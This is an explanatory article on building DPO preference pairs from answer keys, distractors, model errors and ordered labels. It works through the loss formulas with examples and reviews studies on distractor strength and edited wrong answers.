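# Preference pairs built from answer labels and model errors, compared with human-annotated pairs

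## How a model learns from a preferred and a rejected answer

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text, then to imitate good answers to instructions, and often after that on preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, the better one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In the original form of the method, a person reads both answers and picks the better one. But many datasets already record which answer to a question is correct, and a short program can turn that record into a pair without anyone reading the answers again. Both kinds of pair have the same form and go through the same training loss, but they can teach a model different things, as one school question shows.

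Parikh, Scarlatos and colleagues (2025), in *LookAlike*, worked with 1,434 multiple-choice mathematics questions from a large learning platform, meant for pupils aged 10 to 13. One of the questions asks for the solutions of (x + 2)(x − 7) = 0 and offers four options:

- A: x = −2, x = 7
- B: x = 2, x = −7
- C: x = 2, x = 7
- D: x = −2, x = −7

Option A is the ground truth, the answer the dataset records as correct. B, C and D are distractors, the wrong options in a multiple-choice question. A teacher described the mistake that leads to each distractor. For instance, a pupil who picks B has copied the constants out of the brackets and forgotten to change their signs.

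At least three different preference pairs can come out of this question.

| Pair | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | What settles the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right option over distractor | x = −2, x = 7 | x = 2, x = −7 | The answer key |
| Ground truth over the model's own mistake | x = −2, x = 7 | x = 7 (the model lost a solution) | The answer key |
| One free-text answer over another | "A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so x + 2 = 0 or x − 7 = 0. That gives −2 and 7." | "The solutions are −2 and 7." | An annotator |

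The first two pairs are label-derived pairs because a rule creates them from an existing label, without any new human judgment. The second is also an own-error pair, because its rejected answer is a mistake sampled from the model being trained. The third is a human-annotated pair, and both of its answers are correct, as is common. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative, and sometimes both are wrong. The answer key settles the choice between A and B, but no answer key could rank the two explanations in the last row, because it doesn't specify what makes an explanation good. An annotator who prefers brevity might well reverse the ranking.

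To collect human-annotated pairs, a developer generates two answers to each prompt, from one model or from two, and shows them to annotators side by side. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure in unusual detail. Three to five people independently rated each pair on a six-step scale, from the first answer being "much better" to the second being "much better", and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could also mark both answers invalid. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most closely, dropped the sample if those were more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them. This produced 40,476 samples from over 6,400 annotators. Most of this detail rarely reaches the model, because developers commonly reduce the graded scale to a single bit recording which answer won. A human-annotated pair then has the same form as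 one built from an answer key.

### From comparisons to rewards

Training needs some way to get from "this answer beat that one" to a quantity that a computer can optimise. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, recall, originally served to rank sports teams. It gives every answer a number, its reward, and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend on the difference between two rewards:

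$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(q,y_1) - r(q,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here q is the prompt (papers usually write x, but x already appears in the example's equation), y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, r is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is three points higher has a 95% chance. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change these chances, because they depend only on the difference.

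This formula suits human comparisons rather well because it allows for people disagreeing more when two answers are close in quality. It suits an answer key less naturally, since the correct answer is always preferred to the wrong one and the formula gives a probability of 1 only when the gap between their rewards is infinite. However, Sun and colleagues argue that exact probabilities matter little for improving a model, as long as the rewards put the answers in the right order.

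Before 2023, developers usually used such comparisons for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fitted a separate reward model to the pairs, then trained the language model by reinforcement learning to produce answers with high reward. This worked, but it needed a lot of memory. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) count four models that must be held in memory at the same time.

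### Two losses

The simpler alternative to any preference method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers and has no rejected side. A language model writes an answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The SFT loss for one example is the negative logarithm of that product:

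$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid q) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{c,t} \mid q,\, y_{c,<t})$$

The symbol π stands for the model, treated as a table of probabilities, and θ for its adjustable parameters. The answer to imitate is y_c, its token at position t is y_{c,t}, and y_{c,<t} is everything before that token. If the model gives option A a probability of 0.20, the loss is 1.61; at 0.30, it is 1.20. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset.

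The SFT formula doesn't include distractors. They lose some probability indirectly, because the probabilities at each position must sum to one. For example, once the model has written "x =", a higher chance of a minus sign leaves less for the digit 2. But SFT trains the model only to predict each next token of the correct answer, so it doesn't single out the sign error as something to avoid.

A loss with a rejected side came from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the origin of the method now known by the initials DPO. They began from the same goal as RLHF, which is to maximise reward while paying a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model, normally taken just after SFT. For any reward function this goal has an exact solution:

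$$\pi^*(y \mid q) = \frac{1}{Z(q)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(q,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words, the best model π* takes the reference model's probability for each answer and scales it up or down according to the reward. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(q) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing Z(q) would mean adding up over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by turning the equation over and solving for the reward:

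$$r(q,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)} + \beta \log Z(q)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(q) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that a computer can read off the two models. Putting the model in training, π_θ, in the place of π* and taking the negative logarithm of the chance that the chosen answer wins gives the DPO loss for one pair:

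$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid q)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid q)}\right]\right)$$

The rejected answer is y_r. The expression in square brackets is the margin, which measures how much more the trained model has raised the probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. Training no longer needs a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In Lambert's *Lecture 6*, the whole loss takes four lines of code, and the reference model's probabilities for the two answers in each pair need computing only once because that model never changes.

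### One loss by hand

Suppose the reference model gives option A a probability of 0.20 and option B, which has the wrong signs, a probability of 0.40. After some training on the pair "A over B", the model gives A 0.30 and B 0.20. This example uses β = 0.5, as Parikh and colleagues did in their DPO runs on these questions.

1. The chosen answer has gone from 0.20 to 0.30, a ratio of 1.5, whose natural logarithm is 0.405.
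2. The rejected answer has gone from 0.40 to 0.20, a ratio of 0.5, with logarithm −0.693.
3. The margin is 0.405 − (−0.693) = 1.10.
4. Multiplied by β, that is 0.55, and σ(0.55) is 0.634.
5. The loss is −log 0.634 = 0.46.

The same steps give the other rows below. The last column is the weight that the pair carries in the next training step.

| State of the model | P(A) | P(B) | Margin | Loss | Weight |
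|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, identical to the reference model | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Drifted the wrong way | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.92 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| After some training | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| After more training | 0.60 | 0.04 | 3.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

At the start of training, the DPO loss is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) for every pair, even one where the model already gives the right answer 99% of the time. The loss measures change from the reference model, so it doesn't directly reflect how good the model was to begin with.

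The weight comes from the gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the parameters. For one pair, the step follows

$$\beta\, \sigma(-\beta \cdot \text{margin}) \left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid q) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid q)\right]$$

The bracket contains two terms, one that raises the probability of the chosen answer and one that lowers the probability of the rejected answer. The factor in front, σ(−β · margin), scales both. It starts at one half, rises towards 1 if the margin falls below zero, and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, so pairs the model has already separated have less effect on training. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this factor, the model's text could degenerate.

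A smaller β makes the push fade later. With β at 0.1 instead of 0.5, the third row of the table would still have a weight of 0.47, and the model would keep moving away from the reference model for much longer. The loss depends only on the difference between the two pushes, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable.

### Why derive pairs from labels

That calculation does not depend on who ranked the answers. Its inputs are a prompt, two answers and their ranking, and an answer key supplies these as well as an annotator does, usually at a much lower price. Lambert gives an example of a smaller contract for human preference data that costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. A script can turn a file of exam questions into pairs in minutes, and can do so again whenever the model changes. Parikh and colleagues rebuilt the pairs made from the model's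 own errors after every pass through the training data, which is too often for any annotation vendor to keep up.

Preference pairs can also be built from existing answer labels. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) contains more than 194,000 questions from medical entrance exams, each with its correct answer and the other options. Even one pair per question would make a set nearly five times the size of the one that took Wang and colleagues 6,400 annotators. The labels still required expertise, which examiners were paid to supply for another purpose. Researchers have begun to use such labels. *ProDS* (2025), which presents a method for selecting training data, makes pairs from a well-known multiple-choice benchmark by setting the text of the correct option against that of another option picked at random.

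Developers can avoid human annotation this way only when a prompt has a labeled answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of a request for an engaging story, where pace and plot matter but can't be checked against an answer key. For such prompts, developers who want to avoid using annotators generally use another model as a judge. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four answers per prompt, scoring them with a judge model, and pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest.

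A label can also train a model without a pair, through a verifiable reward, which is a score that a program gives by checking the model's answer against the ground truth. *STAIF* (2026) writes the simplest case as a function with the values 0 and 1. In the running example, an answer scores 1 if it names −2 and 7, and 0 otherwise. The model keeps generating new answers, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that score 1 more likely. The same entry in an answer key can therefore serve as a target for SFT, the chosen side of a DPO pair, or the standard for a verifiable reward.

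Current recipes often combine DPO with reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports gains at each stage of training a reasoning model with SFT, then DPO, then verifiable rewards. *Thomson* (2026) uses DPO as a low-compute warm start for reinforcement learning. Other recipes omit preference pairs where possible. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) goes straight from SFT to verifiable rewards because a program can check the answer to every prompt in its reinforcement learning data. Lambert considers DPO a path to a solid model "but not to the best model".

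## Making pairs from right and wrong answer options

Multiple-choice questions give the simplest label-derived pairs. Take a question with K options, one of which the answer key marks as right. A program then does the following:

1. It writes the question, normally with all its options, as the prompt.
2. It takes the right option as the chosen answer.
3. It takes one distractor as the rejected answer and saves the pair.
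4. It repeats step 3 for every other distractor.

Pairing the correct option with each wrong one yields K − 1 pairs for a question with K options. The quadratic equation with options A to D, where A is correct, gives three pairs: A over B, A over C and A over D. The program never pairs B with C, because the answer key doesn't rank the wrong options against each other. Ranking them would require labels that have an order.

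Some developers keep only one pair per question. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, drew one wrong option at random for each item in a mix of school reading tests, commonsense quizzes and language-understanding tasks. One of their datasets, SQuAD V2, has no fixed options. It consists of questions about a passage, some of which can't be answered from the passage. They used "unanswerable" as the rejected answer for answerable questions and a random noun phrase from the passage for the rest.

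Classification labels work the same way, with the classes as the options. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained a model to tell whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. There are two labels, so each of the 283,011 training examples gives one pair, with the correct label preferred over the incorrect one.

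The rule can also be used when the task is to write distractors. As a baseline for their own method, Parikh and colleagues gave the model a pupil's mistake and used the matching distractor as the chosen answer and the question's other distractors as the rejected ones. For example, if option B matches the mistake "forgot to change the signs", B is chosen and C and D are rejected. The distractors supplied by the question writers limit the number of such pairs, which was one reason for generating more.

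### Letter, text or reasoned answer

The two sides of a pair can be option letters, the full text of the options, or reasoning that ends in an option. In each form, the model can lower the loss in a different way without learning the subject.

When the answers in the pairs are letters, a model can learn the shortcut of favouring a letter that is right more often than the others. Suppose A is the right answer to 40% of a set of four-option questions. A is the chosen answer in three pairs for each of those questions and the rejected answer in one pair for each of the others. On average, A is chosen 1.2 times per question and rejected 0.6 times, so a model can lower its loss by favouring A whatever the question is. If A is right 25% of the time, both averages are 0.75 and the advantage disappears. Shuffling the options before making the pairs produces this balance.

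Full option text contains more information, but also more surface features. If question writers tend to make the right option longer, perhaps because it needs qualifications to be true, the model can learn to prefer longer answers. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes filtering pairs ranked by a judge model to remove any in which one answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. The same filter would suit pairs made from option text.

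Text also changes which part of the answer the pair trains. Options A and D both begin "x = −2, x =", then one has 7 and the other −7. The model gives this shared opening the same probability in both answers, so it cancels out of the margin. The pair therefore trains only what follows, whereas SFT on option A would train the −2 as well. Options A and B differ from the first sign, so preferring A over B trains everything from that sign onward.

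Exam datasets seldom include reasoning for each wrong option, so developers usually sample answers from a model and sort them by the option they end in. *Q-Reflector* (2026) does this for a model that judges actions in a graphical interface from screenshots taken before and after. Sampling five responses per input produced 559 usable pairs from 880 training examples. The paper labels responses as chosen or rejected by their final verdict alone, and notes that a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. With two possible verdicts, a blind guess is right half the time, and the response is then labeled as chosen even if its reasoning is wrong.

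Including reasoning in the training target can also weaken the training signal from the label. Mahajan and Rangaswamy (2025), in *Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs*, classified Indian social media posts as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous speech. Asking for a justification before the label helped models that had not been fine-tuned. But in SFT, models trained on the label alone did better than models trained on both, probably because the justification makes up most of the tokens in the longer target and therefore contributes most of the loss.

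### What a pair adds to the label

SFT has no rejected side, but over a closed set of options it still pushes every distractor down. Let the answer be a single letter, and suppose that the model puts all its probability on the K letters. The network gives each letter j a score z_j, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With c for the right option, the SFT loss becomes

$$-\log \pi_\theta(c \mid q) = -\log \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq c} e^{\,z_j - z_c}\Big)$$

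Every term in the last sum compares one distractor with the right option. Lowering the loss means widening the gaps between their scores, so SFT on the right letter already compares it with all the wrong ones. Each gradient step raises the right option's score in proportion to 1 − π(c) and lowers each distractor's score in proportion to that distractor's probability.

A DPO pair changes the scores of fewer options. The step for "A over B" raises A's score and lowers B's by the same amount, leaving the scores of C and D unchanged. The table shows one step of each kind from the same starting point, with β = 0.5 and a step size of 1.

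| | A (right) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| SFT on A | 0.429 | 0.259 | 0.188 | 0.124 |
| DPO on "A over B" only | 0.265 | 0.322 | 0.258 | 0.155 |
| DPO on all three pairs | 0.405 | 0.298 | 0.186 | 0.112 |

The overall size of the steps depends on β and means little here; the pattern is what matters. After the single pair, C and D have become slightly *more* likely, because they pick up some of what B lost. With all three pairs every distractor falls, but DPO pushes their scores down equally, whereas SFT pushes hardest on B, the one the model currently favours. (In a real network the options share parameters, so a step on one pair spills over to the others.)

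With only two options the resemblance becomes very close. The SFT loss is then −log σ(z_c − z_r). Feng and Yang write their DPO loss without the reference model, and for two labels that comes to −log σ(β(z_c − z_r)), the same function with a scaling factor. It is no surprise that their results nearly tie:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

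Each figure comes from a single run of a small model with 124 million parameters. Feng and Yang treat the differences as descriptive and attribute the tie to the similarity of the two training signals.

Putting the reference model back changes the starting line. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, show that DPO is ordinary cross-entropy, the loss of a standard classifier, applied to a choice between two classes. The probability of the "chosen" class is

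$$p_c = \frac{\rho_c^{\,\beta}}{\rho_c^{\,\beta} + \rho_r^{\,\beta}}, \qquad \rho_y = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)}$$

Both ratios start at 1, so every pair begins at even odds.

This affects which questions training focuses on. If the model already gives the right letter 99% of the time, SFT changes it very little, since 1 − π(c) is 0.01, while DPO starts with its usual weight of one half. On a hard question, DPO gives less weight than SFT. Suppose the model favours B over the correct answer, A, by 100 to 1, and training cuts this to 10 to 1. With β = 0.5, the pair's weight drops from 0.50 to 0.24, although the model still picks B almost every time. SFT's weighting looks more sensible for raising accuracy on a closed set of options, but DPO keeps the model tied to the reference model and explicitly pushes against a particular wrong answer.

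The experiments so far give no strong reason to expect training on the pairs to work better than training on the label alone. Mahajan and Rangaswamy applied DPO to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT, with the correct class as the chosen answer and the most probable wrong class as the rejected one. Macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts every class equally, fell from 69.52 to 68.40, though the drop may be noise because they had only 790 examples for this stage. They conclude that DPO suits style and preference better than classification.

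Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović did see large gains. Their 551-million-parameter model scored 53.8% on school reading tests after SFT and 61.6% after DPO, and its score on commonsense questions rose from 53.0% to 57.1%. However, the DPO stage used nearly three times as much computing time as SFT, added more datasets, and also trained an additional scoring component. They didn't run SFT for equally long, so some or all of the gain could come from more training on the same questions.

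A loss can also take all the distractors at once. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, worked on recommending the next item from a user's history, where there is one right item and any number of wrong ones. Their loss, S-DPO, compares the right item with a whole set of rejected items R:

$$L_{\text{S-DPO}} = -\log \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c} + \sum_{j \in R} e^{r_j}}, \qquad r_j = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(j \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j \mid q)}$$

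With one rejected item, this is the DPO loss. If β is 1, the reference model gives every option the same probability, and R contains all the distractors of a closed set, the loss reduces to −log π(c), which is again the SFT loss. DPO and SFT are therefore special cases of the same loss that differ in their reference model and in how many wrong answers they include. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) also allows several chosen answers, which would suit questions with more than one right option.

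Chen and colleagues note that S-DPO gives the most weight to "hard" negatives, meaning wrong items with a relatively high reward. But the reward measures how much the model's probability for an item has changed from the reference model's. At the first step it is zero for every item, so an absurd distractor gets the same weight as a tempting one. If tempting distractors should get more weight, the developer has to select them.

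### Weak and strong distractors

The most detailed evidence on that choice comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which does not use DPO pairs. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) had models reason about a question and pick an option, and rewarded only the right one. The distractors in the prompt matter because they determine which mistakes the model can make.

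Guo and colleagues start from answers that are right for the wrong reasons. They call the resulting rewards spurious, and write their probability as

$$P_{\text{spurious}} = \Pr[\text{right option} \mid \text{wrong reasoning}] \cdot \Pr[\text{wrong reasoning}]$$

$$\Pr[\text{right option} \mid \text{wrong reasoning}] = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here n is the number of options, λ is the share of blind guessing, and s is the chance that the model still picks the right option after bad reasoning because the distractors are easy to rule out. More options reduce the guessing term, and better distractors reduce s. Suppose, for illustration, that the reasoning is wrong 60% of the time and λ is 0.5. Two options with a weak distractor (s = 0.8) then give a spurious reward 39% of the time. Ten options with equally weak distractors reduce this to 27%, while two options with one strong distractor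 (s = 0.2) reduce it to 21%.

The researchers also measured spurious rewards directly, using a model to judge the reasoning and people to check its judgments. Going from two options to ten reduced the rate from 24.1% to 9.5%. Improving the distractors, as described below, reduced it from 26.0% to 11.0%.

To study the effect of the number of options, they took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and made versions with fewer wrong options. The table gives accuracy in percent for the fewest and the most options.

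| Model | Options in training | Two-option test | Ten-option test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 80.27 | 52.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 76.98 | 58.61 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2 | 77.61 | 46.66 |
| Qwen2-7B | 10 | 68.68 | 50.07 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 86.13 | 62.92 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | 83.79 | 67.94 |

With small exceptions, models did best when the test had as many options as the training questions. Two-option training barely improved the 14-billion-parameter model's score on the ten-option test, which was 62.63 before any training. Letter frequency is probably part of the cause again. After two-option training, the models answered A or B too often, even when the right answers were spread evenly over ten letters.

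Adding options back recovered much of the loss. When Llama generated eight extra distractors for each two-option question and was trained on the result, its ten-option score rose from 52.44 to 56.12. Qwen2-7B went from 46.66 to 50.71, slightly above its score with the original ten options. Distractors from much larger models worked about equally well, which suggests that the format mattered more than any knowledge they contained. Training on a mixture of option counts also did well on average across the tests.

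This suggests that an easy precaution for DPO is to list all K options in the prompt, even when a pair rejects only one distractor. Listing only the two options in the pair would recreate two-option training. None of these studies tried this precaution.

Guo and colleagues then kept two options and varied which distractor stayed. To estimate a distractor's strength, they sampled eight answers to the full question and counted how many of the wrong ones were that distractor. All scores below are percentages on the ten-option test.

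| Distractor kept | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.44 | 46.66 |
| Weakest for the trained model | 49.36 | 39.87 |
| Strongest for the trained model | 53.22 | 46.98 |
| Strongest for the other of these two models | 52.25 | 46.94 |
| Strongest for DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.13 | 46.41 |

Avoiding weak distractors seems to matter much more than finding the strongest ones. Compared with choosing distractors at random, choosing weak ones lowered scores by 3.1 points for Llama and 6.8 for Qwen, while choosing the strongest raised them by only 0.8 and 0.3 points. The test has 1,413 questions, so each score has a sampling error of about 1.3 points, and gains that small could easily be chance. These results support a narrower claim than that of Guo and colleagues, who emphasise that strong distractors are essential and that those chosen with the trained model itself work best.

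The training curves show why weak distractors hurt. With the weakest distractor, the model's answers became shorter, and the share of questions it got right in every sampled attempt rose quickly. The model can't learn from a question when all its attempts earn the same reward.

From there the researchers went on to rewrite the distractors. Their procedure, Iterative Distractor Curation, first discards distractors that never mislead the model and asks a language model for replacements. Once the question has a full set, it repeatedly tries to replace the weakest one, and keeps the new candidate only if it misleads the model more often. They ran seven rounds on about 10,000 four-option medical exam questions, which added less than 10% to the total running time. These are the average accuracies over five medical tests:

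| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.39 | 48.63 |
| Original options | 40.89 | 49.45 |
| Options removed, short answers instead | 40.83 | 50.46 |
| Rewritten distractors | 42.62 | 51.90 |

The paper's headline gains of 3.23 and 3.27 points are over the untrained models. Compared with training on the original options, rewriting added 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. The paper also reports repeated runs, but their baseline averages (39.33 and 48.59) match the untrained models, not the models trained on the original options, so they don't establish how reliable the smaller gains are. The evidence is better on law questions, where a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 68.3% over three runs with the original options and 71.1% with rewritten ones.

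One worked example in the paper raises doubt about the strength estimate. In a question about a heart murmur, the three original distractors never misled the model at first. After several rounds of rewriting, the procedure produced the same three distractors, word for word, and counted them as "effective", so a handful of sampled answers is evidently a noisy measure of strength.

Rewriting can also turn a distractor into a correct answer. In a check of 5,000 questions, 222 at some point received a candidate that meant the same as the right option, such as "thiamine" where the answer was "vitamin B1". The procedure screens these out. A developer who writes new distractors for DPO pairs needs the same screening, because otherwise some pairs will label a correct answer as rejected.

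It is unclear how far this carries over to DPO. Under verifiable rewards, a distractor that the model never picks produces no wrong answers and so no contrast. DPO still rejects that distractor, with full initial weight, but the model already gives it little probability, so there is little to reduce. Tempting distractors would therefore be more useful in DPO too. However, Mahajan and Rangaswamy used the most tempting wrong class and gained nothing.

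### Changing only the answer

A developer can also make the wrong answer by editing the right one. This is most useful for long answers, because two long texts written independently differ in many ways unrelated to correctness.

*MARD* (Riyazat, Lelo and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to drug interactions. Its model receives database facts about two drugs and writes several steps of reasoning, followed by a structured prediction: the family of mechanism, a subtype, and which drug acts on which. For the antifungal voriconazole and the cancer drug axitinib, the right answer is that voriconazole inhibits axitinib's metabolism, raising its level in the body. To make a rejected answer, a program changes only the final-answer field and leaves every other byte the same. The program might reverse the direction, so that axitinib acts on voriconazole, or swap in another subtype or another family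 of mechanism. One kind of edit always inserts the most common family, which the model tended to overuse.

The model therefore can't tell the two sides apart by length, style, fluency or the amount of hedging. If the answer field comes last, the reasoning before it has the same probability on both sides and cancels out of the loss, just as "x = −2, x =" did, so the training signal comes entirely from the prediction.

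Macro-F1 on validation data rose from 0.651 to 0.797 in the DPO stage. That stage also included pairs that reward the model for giving consistent answers when the two drugs switch places, and it weighted each pair by the score of a separate reward model, so the increase is not due to the edited answers alone. Leaving out one kind of edit gives a better idea of how much it contributed. Without the swaps between related mechanism families, macro-F1 fell by 4.9 points.

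Because the identical reasoning in each pair cancels out, these pairs can't directly teach a model to reason better. Riyazat and colleagues found that the reasoning and the final answer still disagreed for 34% to 56% of drug pairs, depending on the test set. They take this as a sign that the model doesn't simply invent reasons to fit an answer. But a pharmacist checking the output would often find an explanation that points to a different conclusion from the model's answer.

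Grid puzzles need constructed wrong answers for another reason: they have no list of options. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. A 10 × 10 grid with ten colours allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers, nearly all of them absurd. Yang, Li and Wang (2026), in *DIARC*, kept the puzzle unchanged and made plausible wrong grids in three ways:

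- **Altering the right grid.** The program applies one of 28 visual changes, such as shifting everything by 10%, thinning the shapes, or swapping a few cells along their edges.
- **Reversing part of the rule.** For puzzles whose rule exists as a short computer program, it inverts one common operation and runs the result.
- **Rewriting the rule.** The language model GPT-5.4 edits the program of a single puzzle into something close to its opposite.

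DPO on these pairs improved on the SFT model in all 18 combinations of three models and six puzzle collections, by 2.48 points on average. That average uses whichever way of constructing the pairs worked best for each combination. When the same family of visual changes was used throughout, the average gain was between 1.7 and 2.0 points, and three of the four families made one of the models worse on the harder ARC-AGI-2 collection. The SFT model also didn't receive the extra training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the wrong grids from that of more training.

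The full system generates several candidate grids and then selects among them. In a further analysis, the DPO-trained models solved an average of 4.6 more puzzles per collection. About half of these came from generating a correct grid that the earlier model had missed, and the rest from selecting a correct grid that both models had generated. Training on the pairs improved how the models ranked answers, as one would expect from comparisons, and also improved the answers they generated.

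Variety among the wrong answers may matter too. When Yang and colleagues used GPT-5.4's edits for 100, 200 and 400 puzzles, Llama scored 60.12, 59.13 and 59.62, compared with 59.38 after SFT, and the other two models' scores also dipped at 200. They attribute the dip to repetition, because a few recurring types of edit dominated the smaller sets. That is plausible, but a point on this test is only four puzzles, and all three models did better with 100 edits than with 200, even though repetition should do the most harm in the smallest set.

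## Making pairs from ordered labels

An answer key ranks one option above the others but leaves the others unranked. Many other labels have an order, such as a doctor's grading of a rash as mild, moderate or severe, a teacher's mark out of six for an essay, or a laboratory's measurement of how much heat a protein withstands. A program can use this order to also build pairs in which neither side is the ground truth.

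Ordered labels can rank either the items being graded or the possible grades. If teachers gave essay A a 5 and essay B a 3 on the same assignment, the assignment becomes the prompt, A the chosen answer and B the rejected one. When the model's task is to name a severity grade, the prompt is a single case and the possible answers are the levels of the scale, which the program ranks by their distance from the recorded level.

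Both answers in a pair should respond to the same prompt. Ferragu, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) point out in *g-DPO* that when two answers belong to different prompts, the ratio of their probabilities mostly reflects the difference between the prompts. They train language models that generate proteins, using laboratory measurements to rank the variants of one natural protein. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of variants. With 474 variants there are 112,101 pairs, and with 1,833 there are almost 1.7 million. A five-level scale gives at most ten pairs per case, so the difficulty is deciding which pairs make sense.

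### Five levels, ten pairs

Suppose the levels are 1 (none), 2 (mild), 3 (moderate), 4 (severe) and 5 (critical), and the ground truth for a case is 2. Levels 1 to 5 are then 1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps from the truth.

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth over a wrong level | 2 over 1, 2 over 3, 2 over 4, 2 over 5 | 4 |
| Nearer wrong level over a farther one | 1 over 4, 1 over 5, 3 over 4, 3 over 5, 4 over 5 | 5 |
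| Tie | 1 and 3 | 1 |

Counting steps assumes that they are equal, which isn't guaranteed with ordinal labels. Levels 3, 4 and 5 lie on the same side of the truth, so 3 is nearer than 4 and 4 is nearer than 5 whatever the size of the steps. But "1 over 4", "1 over 5" and the tie between 1 and 3 compare levels on opposite sides, so they depend on the assumption. A doctor who thinks it is worse to miss a mild illness than to call it severe would reverse "1 over 4".

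### Which pairs to keep

A developer can keep all nine ordered pairs or only some of them. The table shows one training step under several rules for choosing pairs, starting from a model that gives every level a probability of 0.20. As in the earlier example with four options, β is 0.5 and the step size is 1. The last column gives the average distance from the truth if the model answers with these probabilities. Before the step, this distance is 1.40 levels.

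| Pairs kept | Number | P(1) | P(2), truth | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ordered pairs | 9 | 0.205 | 0.434 | 0.205 | 0.097 | 0.059 | 0.78 |
| Truth over each wrong level | 4 | 0.134 | 0.466 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.93 |
| Distance gap of at least two | 4 | 0.235 | 0.302 | 0.235 | 0.142 | 0.086 | 1.01 |
| Adjacent distances only | 5 | 0.192 | 0.317 | 0.192 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 1.13 |
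| Top against bottom | 1 | 0.198 | 0.254 | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.154 | 1.25 |

The first two rules are the easiest to compare because they raise the correct level's score by the same amount. Using only pairs that prefer the correct level to a wrong one makes the correct answer more likely, but spreads the remaining mistakes evenly. Adding the five wrong-over-wrong pairs moves those mistakes closer to the correct level, but also makes levels 1 and 3 slightly more likely than they were at the start. The extra pairs help if the developer considers calling a mild case critical much worse than calling it moderate, but hurt if only exact matches count.

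A minimum gap of two leaves four pairs, which are 2 over 4, 2 over 5, 1 over 5 and 3 over 5. Its main advantage is robustness to small labeling errors. If the case was really moderate and the annotator labeled it one level too low, two of the nine ordered pairs, 2 over 3 and 1 over 4, are reversed. None of the four remaining pairs is reversed, though two become ties. In general, a one-level error changes each distance by at most one, so it can close a gap of two but can't reverse it.

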